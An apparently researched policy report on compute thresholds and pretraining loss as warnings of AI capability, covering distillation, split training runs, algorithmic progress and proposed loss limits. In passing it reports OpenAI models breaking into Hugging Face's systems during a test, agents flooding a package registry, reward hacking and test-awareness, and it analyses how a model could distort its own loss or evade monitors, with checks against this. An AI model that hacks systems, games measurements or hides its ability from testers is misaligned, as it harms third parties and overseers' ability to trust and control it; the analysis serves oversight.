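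Reward models are harder to assess because Epoch gives no typical figure for their share of compute. They can require a developer to generate and grade millions of responses, and OpenAI researchers partly credited them for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Counting this compute would be simple because the developer has the logs. The Commission's exemption for research could also become difficult to apply, because it covers compute that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans, and AI agents now run many of the experiments.

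These omissions matter more as reasoning training grows. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch. In 2025, Epoch estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with fourfold to fivefold a year for pretraining. Growth that fast cannot last once reasoning training uses most of a developer's chips, but by then reasoning training could make up most of the total.

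Splitting a run among several data centres hides its total compute from anyone who sees only one site. The run needs no less compute, and its legal total stays the same because all these laws count by model. If three cloud providers each host a third of the example run, each sees 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. To close this gap, the developer would give each run one identifier that all its providers record, and a regulator would add up the compute recorded under it.

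Splitting a run between companies is more complicated. When a consortium has a model built, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the developer, but it decides case by case. If companies train models separately and then merge them, the compute used to train all of them counts. The Illinois bill's definition of a person includes a group acting in concert, which should cover an openly joint run. Companies that take turns training a model without a formal agreement are more likely to escape the count, as the example of the downloaded model showed.

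All these adjustments would be easier if developers itemised their training compute instead of reporting a single total. They could list pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic data, reward models, inherited models and teachers separately. Regulators could then change what counts without asking for new records. They could also avoid multiplying estimated savings together, which would be risky because, as Epoch points out, researchers don't understand well how these methods interact.

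### Deliberate avoidance and ordinary efficiency

Developers have good reasons to use most of these techniques even where no threshold applies. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, and Epoch explains the practice by noting that small models are faster and cheaper to run. The count understates the model's capability by the same amount whatever the motive, so motive should make little difference to the design of a counting rule, though it matters when a regulator decides whether to punish a developer.

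A choice that makes sense only because of the threshold would be evidence of deliberate avoidance. For example, a developer might stop a run just short of 10^25 while the model was still improving, or pay extra to divide a run among companies. Internal messages could also state the reason. A regulator could look for bunching, as economists do with incomes just below a tax threshold, by comparing the number of models reported slightly below 10^25 with the number slightly above. With few models and a 30% margin of error, only a pronounced cluster would be much evidence of avoidance.

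Pistillo and Villalobos describe what developers could do but do not document any company doing it to escape a rule. Epoch attributes the same practices to cost and performance. Their work is good evidence that the gaps exist but weak evidence that anyone has used them on purpose. Companies whose models would land just above the 10^25 threshold are probably the most tempted, since a developer aiming for the best possible model would have to give up a great deal of compute to stay below it.

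The main current dispute is about distillation across borders. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. The two positions are compatible, because distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones.

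Sources disagree more sharply about how much distillation contributed. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The reported accusation is that the companies took capability from American models, not that they tried to stay below a compute threshold, so it is not evidence of deliberate avoidance in the sense used here.

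The disagreement affects how far to trust the count. If the American official is right, the compute used to train these Chinese models greatly understates what they can do. If the people close to the developers are right, the error is smaller. Records of how many tokens the suspected accounts collected would help establish its scale. A laboratory could then train the same student model with and without a similar quantity of a teacher's output, and measure how much more compute the student needs to reach the same performance without it.

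## How much warning training compute gives

Even a complete and honest count of training compute works as a warning only if dangerous capabilities tend to require a lot of compute. In 2024, as the first compute thresholds were being written into law, researchers disagreed about how far this was true and how long it would stay true. The models and incidents of 2026 have since tested both views.

### The arguments of 2024

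Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for compute as a first filter. They noted that compute is linked to capability, is known early and can be checked by outsiders. They also pointed out that it tracks cost, so a high threshold falls mainly on companies that can afford to comply.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece from the same year, described how such a filter would work. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and governments would restrict only models whose results justified it. If a whole generation of models proved harmless, the threshold could rise. The scheme was meant for capabilities that no model yet had but the next generation might, such as giving an amateur serious help with a biological weapon. It relied on the observation that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained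 with the most compute.

The piece also discusses testing every new model directly. That would be more accurate, but the expense could ruin start-ups, and most of the models tested would obviously pose no such risk.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against relying on compute thresholds because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, fine-tuning, access to tools and longer reasoning can all make a model more capable while adding little to its training compute. Researchers can use compute to predict how well a model will predict text, but they are much worse at predicting which abilities it will have. So there is no good reason to expect a given dangerous skill to appear at 10^26 FLOP rather than at a tenth of that.

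One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Llama 3 8B outperformed the following year with less than a twentieth of the parameters. But Llama trained on about 15 trillion tokens, against Falcon's 3.5 trillion, so by the design formula it used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP against Falcon's 3.8 × 10^24. That is about a fifth of the compute, a large reduction, but much smaller than the difference in size. Falcon was also not especially efficient for its time.

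The two sides agreed more than their papers' titles suggest. Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is a crude measure and that thresholds would need updating. Hooker's recommendations included thresholds that move with the field and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Their main disagreement was over whether the link between compute and capability would hold long enough between updates to be useful.

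### How better methods erode a fixed threshold

Algorithmic progress means that developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. Suppose a capability takes C FLOP today, the threshold is L, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year. The capability then drops below the threshold after t years:

t = log(C / L) / log(g)

If g is 3, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 FLOP in about 2.1 years. If g is 10, that reduction will take one year.

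*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, is the source of the standard measurement. It used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The table uses these estimates to show how long a threshold lasts, and adds the tenfold rate for comparison.

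| Compute needed halves every | Fall per year | Time to fall threefold | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 22 months | 47 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 13 months | 27 months |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 8 months | 17 months |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 6 months | 12 months |

A legislature that set a threshold with a tenfold margin could leave it unchanged for almost four years at the slow end of the interval, but for less than a year and a half at the fast end. These estimates also stop in 2023, before reasoning training became common, and they measure how well models predict text rather than their skill at hacking or biology.

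The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues tried to reproduce the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023, which earlier work had estimated at a factor of 22,000. Their experiments on small models, together with published results, accounted for a factor of less than 100. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, mainly the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Progress for small models has therefore been much slower than the headline rate suggests. A regulator who applied that rate to a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would probably overestimate how quickly the threshold erodes, though the same rate could be about right for 10^26 FLOP.

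There are only guesses for 2026. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, guessed in a LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that new pretraining methods had raised effective compute about threefold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by a factor for how much methods have improved. Nesov gave the example of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0. If it took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer with the new methods could match it with 10^26 FLOP, which is the threshold in the American state laws.

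A threefold gain equals a little more than a year of progress at the table's central rate, and a developer gets all of it as soon as it adopts the methods. The formula assumes a steady decline, so it can badly overstate the time left when improvements arrive in jumps. Outsiders may not learn of a jump for months, because companies have commercial reasons to keep new training methods secret.

### Frontier models below the threshold

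On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. The models below that threshold included some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. McCandlish also said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better methods, and that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models need, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN noted, so an omitted training stage does not explain the low totals.

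This is strong evidence for Hooker's side. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that, by outside estimates, a few models had passed 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and it expected other major laboratories to follow soon. If those estimates were right, some Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with less compute than competitors had used a year earlier, and the leading models no longer always had the largest training runs.

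But "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. If so, the threshold covered Anthropic's strongest models but missed the tier below, which includes several Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8. That is tolerable for a warning about capabilities that no earlier model had, but poor for a law meant to cover every model with a given dangerous capability.

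The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can check training compute. Nesov, who follows the subject closely, had earlier made a careful estimate that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The revised guess halves the number of chips to 25,000 and also halves their assumed speed, because it assumes 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit. Together, these changes reduce the estimate to a quarter, about 7.5 × 10^25, and move the models from well above the threshold to below it.

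Cloud providers could still check the training compute figure against their billing records, but most American law does not require this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's law place obligations only on model developers. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered compute providers and auditors. AI labs usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures had a downside. Regulators who want this indicator to be checkable will probably have to require the billing records.

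A compute threshold can also miss models with weak safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of DeepSeek, whose latest models in October 2025 fell below the 10^26 threshold. American government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. No plausible change to the threshold would help, because compute has little to do with how well a developer protects a model against misuse.

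The low figures also matter for international agreements. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposed agreement under which developers would publish their improved methods, assuming that inspectors would watch every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters than the plan assumed, and there are many more of those. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan's designers had thought, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which McCandlish's statement does not establish.

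### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

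The law requires a report only if the incident involves a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and is serious enough to count as critical. Either threshold could have excluded this incident, and Snow's remark is consistent with either explanation.

McCandlish blames the compute threshold, according to IT之家. That may be correct but is hard to confirm. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that public data do not establish whether the internal model mainly responsible was above or below 10^26.

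The definition of harm was probably enough by itself to exclude the incident. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require physical harm that has already happened. For example, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A catastrophic risk counts only if it has materialised, which the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, but only when this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI thinks no developer can judge this with confidence. It concludes that the law will often not cover an AI agent that escapes a test environment and carries out a cyberattack.

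Both thresholds may have applied, but the evidence for the harm definition is much better. An executive order from Newsom asked officials to recommend a new definition of critical safety incident that would include loss of control of this kind. That change would not have been needed if the compute threshold had been the only obstacle.

A third possible gap concerns frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wants to amend the law to cover these models and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. The amendment would help only with models trained using more than 10^26 operations, unless legislators also changed the definition of a frontier model.

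The EU AI Act's threshold is 10^25, so Europe provides a rough test of what a lower threshold would have achieved. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face incident to the European Commission's AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI found it uncertain whether the Act required this. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property, and the case for reporting relies on non-binding guidance that adds serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software packages. Lowering a compute threshold does little for incident reporting if the definition of an incident is too narrow.

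A higher compute reading would not have prevented the break-in either. A compute filter is supposed to select models for testing, and OpenAI was already testing these models when the incident happened. The problem was inadequate security during the tests. California's attorney general makes a similar claim in a lawsuit filed in November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the suit calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices.

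There are several ideas for fixing the law. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In November the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which contains recommendations for new legislation. They include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing, and baseline standards for all AI companies, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

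The Institute for Law & AI would still use compute but place the reporting duty on the developer. Any company that qualifies as a frontier developer would have to report incidents involving any of its foundation models, including internal ones and those still in training. Compute is a crude measure, but this is a better use of it, because a company's largest training run is a fairly good sign that it has the staff, chips and methods to build dangerous models, even when a particular model took much less compute.

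### False alarms above 10^25

Lower thresholds produce fewer misses but cover more models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published in April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed the legal thresholds by the end of 2028. Their 90% confidence intervals were 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also expected the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year.

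These counts include both true and false alarms. Suppose that 200 models exceed 10^25 FLOP and that 20 of them have a capability worth restricting. A regulator who examined all 200 would make nine unnecessary examinations for each useful one. That might be acceptable if an examination takes a week and a missed model could help someone start an epidemic. It would be much harder to justify if each examination took a specialist team three months, since all 200 would then take 50 team-years.

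McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the forecast may be too high. Such a forecast starts from estimates of how much compute existing models used. If developers are getting more from each operation than outsiders assumed, some of the models expected to cross a threshold will stay below it. A lower count for this reason would be only partly good news, because the threshold would miss more of the capable models.

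Whether an alarm is false also depends on what the threshold is for. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 may be considerably more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2024, yet have no capability that freely downloadable models lack. An alarm for the 2028 model is false if the threshold is meant to detect capabilities that no model has had before, and such a threshold should rise with the largest training runs. If the threshold is instead meant to control a capability already known to be dangerous, the alarm is correct, and the threshold should fall as less compute is needed to reach that capability. A single threshold therefore can't serve both purposes for long. The Transformer piece noted this choice in 2024 but left it open because it covered only the detection of new capabilities.

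A relative threshold for new capabilities would keep the number of alarms manageable. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, and their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But while companies keep the sizes of their runs secret, a developer could not work out whether its own model was covered. One very large run could also release dozens of other models from regulation at once.

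### Whether to lower the American threshold to 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the 10^26 threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish argues that a 10^26 threshold may miss highly capable models, and that this problem may get worse as AI does more of the research on training methods. McCandlish also wants rules to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

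One objection to a lower threshold is that it would burden smaller developers. Training costs give a rough idea of who would be affected. With the chips from the earlier example at 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, which costs about $14 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour. Many start-ups can raise that much, but few can raise the roughly $140 million needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

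The objection is strong against a threshold that applies to everyone, but weaker against Anthropic's proposal, which covers only large developers. California's law already reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller companies that reach the compute threshold must still publish a brief transparency report, so lowering the threshold for everyone would extend at least that duty to more of them. Companies that sell in Europe already have to check their training compute against a threshold of 10^25 operations.

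Exempting small companies is risky because a company with little revenue can still train a dangerous model. One compromise would be to require every developer above 10^25 FLOP to notify the regulator and report serious incidents, but to require audits and published safety plans only from large companies. A start-up that can spend $14 million on a training run can probably afford to file these notices and reports.

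A large company may also favour a rule because its smaller competitors would find it harder to follow. McCandlish replies that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and would have more models between 10^25 and 10^26. The reasoning is sound if the belief is true. But McCandlish concedes that Anthropic cannot see other developers' figures, so nobody can confirm the belief until those developers publish them.

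In Kumar and Manning's forecast, roughly twice as many models exceed 10^25 as exceed 10^26. By that forecast, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would about double the number of models to examine, and would cover the range in which some frontier models now fall. That seems worth doing, especially if most of the added duties are light. The benefit would be temporary, though. Even if the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold per year, a capability that now takes 10^26 would drop below the new threshold in about two years.

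From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the law's definitions, including the threshold, need changing. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists three criteria: a developer should be able to tell before training whether the law covers it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Compute meets the first two criteria better than a capability test can, but McCandlish's disclosure casts doubt on whether outsiders can verify compute without access to records. Annual review is about fast enough if the compute needed falls threefold a year and legislators act on the advice. Revising the threshold more often would conflict with the first criterion, because a developer planning an autumn run needs to know in the spring which rules will apply.

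### How long before release the reading is available

How much warning training compute gives depends on whether the developer reports planned or measured compute, and on which event the warning is for. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. A regulator that knew the planned compute for a five-week run would also have those five weeks and the time between the plan and the start of training, for a total of more than eight months. That is long enough to arrange outside testing. A regulator would have much less time if the developer released the model soon after training.

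A model can cause harm before it is released, or without ever being released, so the warning often has to come before the developer first gives the model tools and access to the developer's own systems. That can happen as soon as a usable version exists. OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and the incident was already under way when a second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released publicly on July 9. In the five-week example, a compute figure reported at the start of training gives at most five weeks of warning, and one reported at the end gives none.

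An estimate of a training run's compute can sometimes be public before the run starts. Nesov notes that Anthropic has delayed a pretraining run to January 2027 and guesses that it will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, fifteen times the American threshold. This rough estimate is still informative, because even if it were three times too high, the run would use 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would be a good reason to prepare tests in advance. If an estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP were too high by the same factor, the model would be well below the threshold. Compute therefore gives more reliable warning about runs far larger than any before than about models close to a legal threshold.

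A single large run can also produce several models. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with further training, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI now continue pretraining their existing models. In such cases, the first run gives early warning of the whole series, but a later version may add very little to the total training compute. A regulator who waits for another large run could therefore miss a substantial improvement. Developers should report each new version, the compute added since the last one, and the date when staff or other AI systems first used it.

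## Using pretraining loss instead of compute

When a developer finds a more efficient way to train, its compute count falls even if the model is just as capable. Pretraining loss avoids this error because it measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, regardless of the compute used. McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below the American compute threshold, but their loss fell over the year.

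### How loss works and how developers forecast it

To measure loss, a developer runs the model on held-out text, meaning text it did not train on. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −ln p. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens.

Loss = average of −ln p

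Perplexity = e^loss

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.61. Perplexity expresses the loss as the number of equally likely options the model is, in effect, choosing among for each token. If the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.90, perplexity falls from 7.39 to 6.69. OpenAI reports "log-perplexity", which is another name for the loss, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains.

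More compute, cleaner data and better model designs all lower the loss. For a fixed method, the loss usually follows a scaling law, a smooth curve that relates it to training compute C.

Loss = E + A × C^(−b)

A developer estimates E, A and b from small runs. Suppose runs of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP reach losses of 2.50, 2.30 and 2.14. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, which is 0.8 times as much. If that pattern continues, a run of 10^25 FLOP will reach about 2.01 and one of 10^26 about 1.91. The curve levels off at E, here 1.50, because some of the text is unpredictable no matter how much compute the developer uses.

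If better data let the 10^25 FLOP run also reach a loss of 1.91, the improvement would be equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. A loss threshold would catch this improvement, which a compute threshold would miss.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes a forecast of this kind. The company fitted a curve to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's own code. Such a forecast can give as much lead time as a planned compute figure, but the developer has to repeat the small runs whenever it changes its methods.

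Hooker's point that a model's abilities are hard to predict from its compute also applies to its loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a measure that developers could share. They would agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. They would then set further limits in the same way.

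Pretraining loss is useful as a warning indicator because it sums up a wide range of abilities in one number and stays informative after models reach full marks on benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

Pretraining loss also tracks the kind of ability that monitors cannot detect by reading a model's written reasoning, since writing out reasoning does not lower the loss. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) reported that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning, which is a safety problem because it leaves monitors less to read.

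Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki extrapolates from recent models. A model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki does not know what the next capabilities will be, so the predicted range is a reason to prepare tests and safeguards but weak evidence about any particular danger.

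### The two published curves

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, which evaluates AI systems. They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4.

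The table gives some figures from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last column is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so the comparison favours Claude.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
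|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Not published |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

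Anthropic's losses are less than a third of OpenAI's, but this does not mean its models predict text better. OpenAI's test text is private, so Anthropic must have used different text, and some text is much easier to predict.

The companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes equally well, with a total loss of 200. A company whose tokeniser splits the text into 250 tokens would report a loss of 0.80 per token, while one whose tokeniser splits it into 400 would report 0.50, even though both models have a loss of 0.20 per byte. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token.

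Changes over time within one company are easier to interpret. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 to the internal model of November, it fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year, roughly two and a half times as fast. That probably overstates the acceleration, because the later period ends with an unreleased model. Even so, the acceleration is much smaller than OpenAI's.

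LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in 2026 and applied two years of research at once. This explanation fits the difference. If it is right, much of the fall was catching up, and the rate should drop again.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes partly from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the company may not have corrected for GPT-4o's new tokeniser and that it admits its test set is small. Since GPT-4o came out in 2024, the tokeniser change could distort the earlier, flatter part of the curve but would not explain the fall in 2026.

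The explanation affects how much lead time remains. OpenAI's November model is 0.032 above the top of Pachocki's window. OpenAI would reach the window in about two and a half months at the 2026 rate, or about 17 months at the earlier rate. Anyone preparing safeguards should plan for the shorter time until more data are available.

### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the published figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but raised three objections to using it as a limit.

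Pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which can be large. In the table, GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable.

The two measures also accelerated at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in its index to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models, when OpenAI's loss was barely moving. In 2026 OpenAI's loss accelerated, but the index did not speed up as much. METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

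Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. It covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, the capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the 13.3 points for the best models of this kind overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result applies to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the rate of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because developers would move effort into reinforcement learning.

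Kaplan's second objection is that developers can easily game loss. A developer under a limit would want its measured loss to be higher, and it could raise it by changing how training ends or by testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Neither has to make the product worse, and customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. Lowering a capability score, by contrast, would mean selling a weaker product or lying.

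In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If the model gave each token containing a Z a probability of one in a billion, each of those tokens would add 20.7 to the total loss. With one such token in every 200, the average loss would rise by about 0.10, enough to hide eight months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate. They still consider loss harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and think a limit on loss would be useful but weaker than other ways of slowing development.

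The third objection is that a limit would encourage developers to take a smaller pretrained model and give it much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan also cites automated alignment audits of four Claude models, where lower scores mean less misbehaviour. Larger models scored lower, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

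This is weak evidence that stronger pretraining makes models safer. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its good score. Kaplan also concedes that models with lower loss can do more without written reasoning, which is the danger that worries Pachocki. But the point about incentives does not depend on the audits, because limiting one stage of training makes the other more attractive, whichever is safer.

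Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. The capability scores would capture gains that loss misses, but a model can influence them because they are based on its behaviour.

### Whether a model could distort its own loss

Pretraining loss is between an external and a behavioural indicator. A tester measures it from the model's outputs, but when the model is only a predictor and has not yet been trained to pursue tasks. The tester also reads the probabilities directly instead of relying on answers the model writes.

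To distort its test loss, a model would have to give the correct tokens lower probabilities on the test text alone. If it also did so on the training text, pretraining would correct the behaviour because it raises the training loss. The model would therefore have to distinguish test text from training text, which is hard when both are unlabelled and come from similar sources. It would also need a tendency to predict badly on text it recognised as a test, which ordinary pretraining does not reward.

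A low loss is good evidence of a model's ability, provided that the test text has not leaked into training, because a model cannot predict unfamiliar text better than its ability allows. It can predict worse, though, so a high loss is easier to fake.

These protections weaken if pretraining and reinforcement learning overlap. A developer might resume pretraining on a model that has already learned to pursue tasks, or, as Kaplan warns, move text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. In either case, the tester would no longer be measuring a raw predictor. Another AI system could also affect the reading if it wrote the measurement script, as it could with a compute log.

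A tester can check for distortion by measuring the loss on the same passages with and without a heading that identifies them as a safety test. A much higher loss with the heading would be suspicious. The tester could also train a copy of the model briefly on similar text and measure the loss again. If it fell far more than it does for comparable models, the first measurement had understated the model's ability. This would also expose tricks such as the missing letter Z.

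### Conditions for comparing laboratories

An outside checker needs to use the same test text for every laboratory and keep it secret, so that developers cannot train on it or adjust their models to it. Kaplan supports evaluators who work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, and these evaluators could run the test without moving the model. A developer might still record the text during a test, so the checker should replace it regularly. Testing one older model on both texts would show how much of any change in loss came from the new text.

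The sample has to be large enough to detect small differences. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2, an average over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.02, about the size of a full year's progress at OpenAI before 2026. A million tokens would reduce the standard error to 0.002. Real tokens are not independent, so the checker would need more tokens to reach the same precision.

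The result should be in loss per byte, which removes the effect of different tokenisers. The checker also has to give each model the same amount of preceding text, because more context generally makes the next token easier to predict.

To prevent contamination, Ivanov used only text newer than every model's training data. A checker with access to the training data could also search it for copies of the test passages. Leaked passages lower the loss, which tends to cause false alarms. Text written by AI could cause a similar problem, because a model's predecessors may have produced writing that is unusually easy for it to predict. Ivanov's results were nearly the same for code, web pages and other material, but a mixture is still safer than code alone.

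Finally, the checker has to specify which version of the model to measure. The natural choice is the version at the end of pretraining, after the developer has finished lowering the learning rate and before any reinforcement learning. A fingerprint of that version's parameters, together with the later training records, would help show that the released model came from it. Each further round of pretraining would need a new measurement.

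Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.7 applies only to OpenAI's code and tokeniser. Before Anthropic or Google could adopt it as a limit, the checker would have to measure OpenAI's models on the common text and convert the window to the new scale.

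## Tracking chips, data centres and how companies divide their compute

Training compute and pretraining loss both describe a particular model. Before a developer can train one, somebody has to pay for a data centre, connect it to the grid and fill it with chips. These steps leave traces months or years before training starts.

### What outsiders can see before a training run

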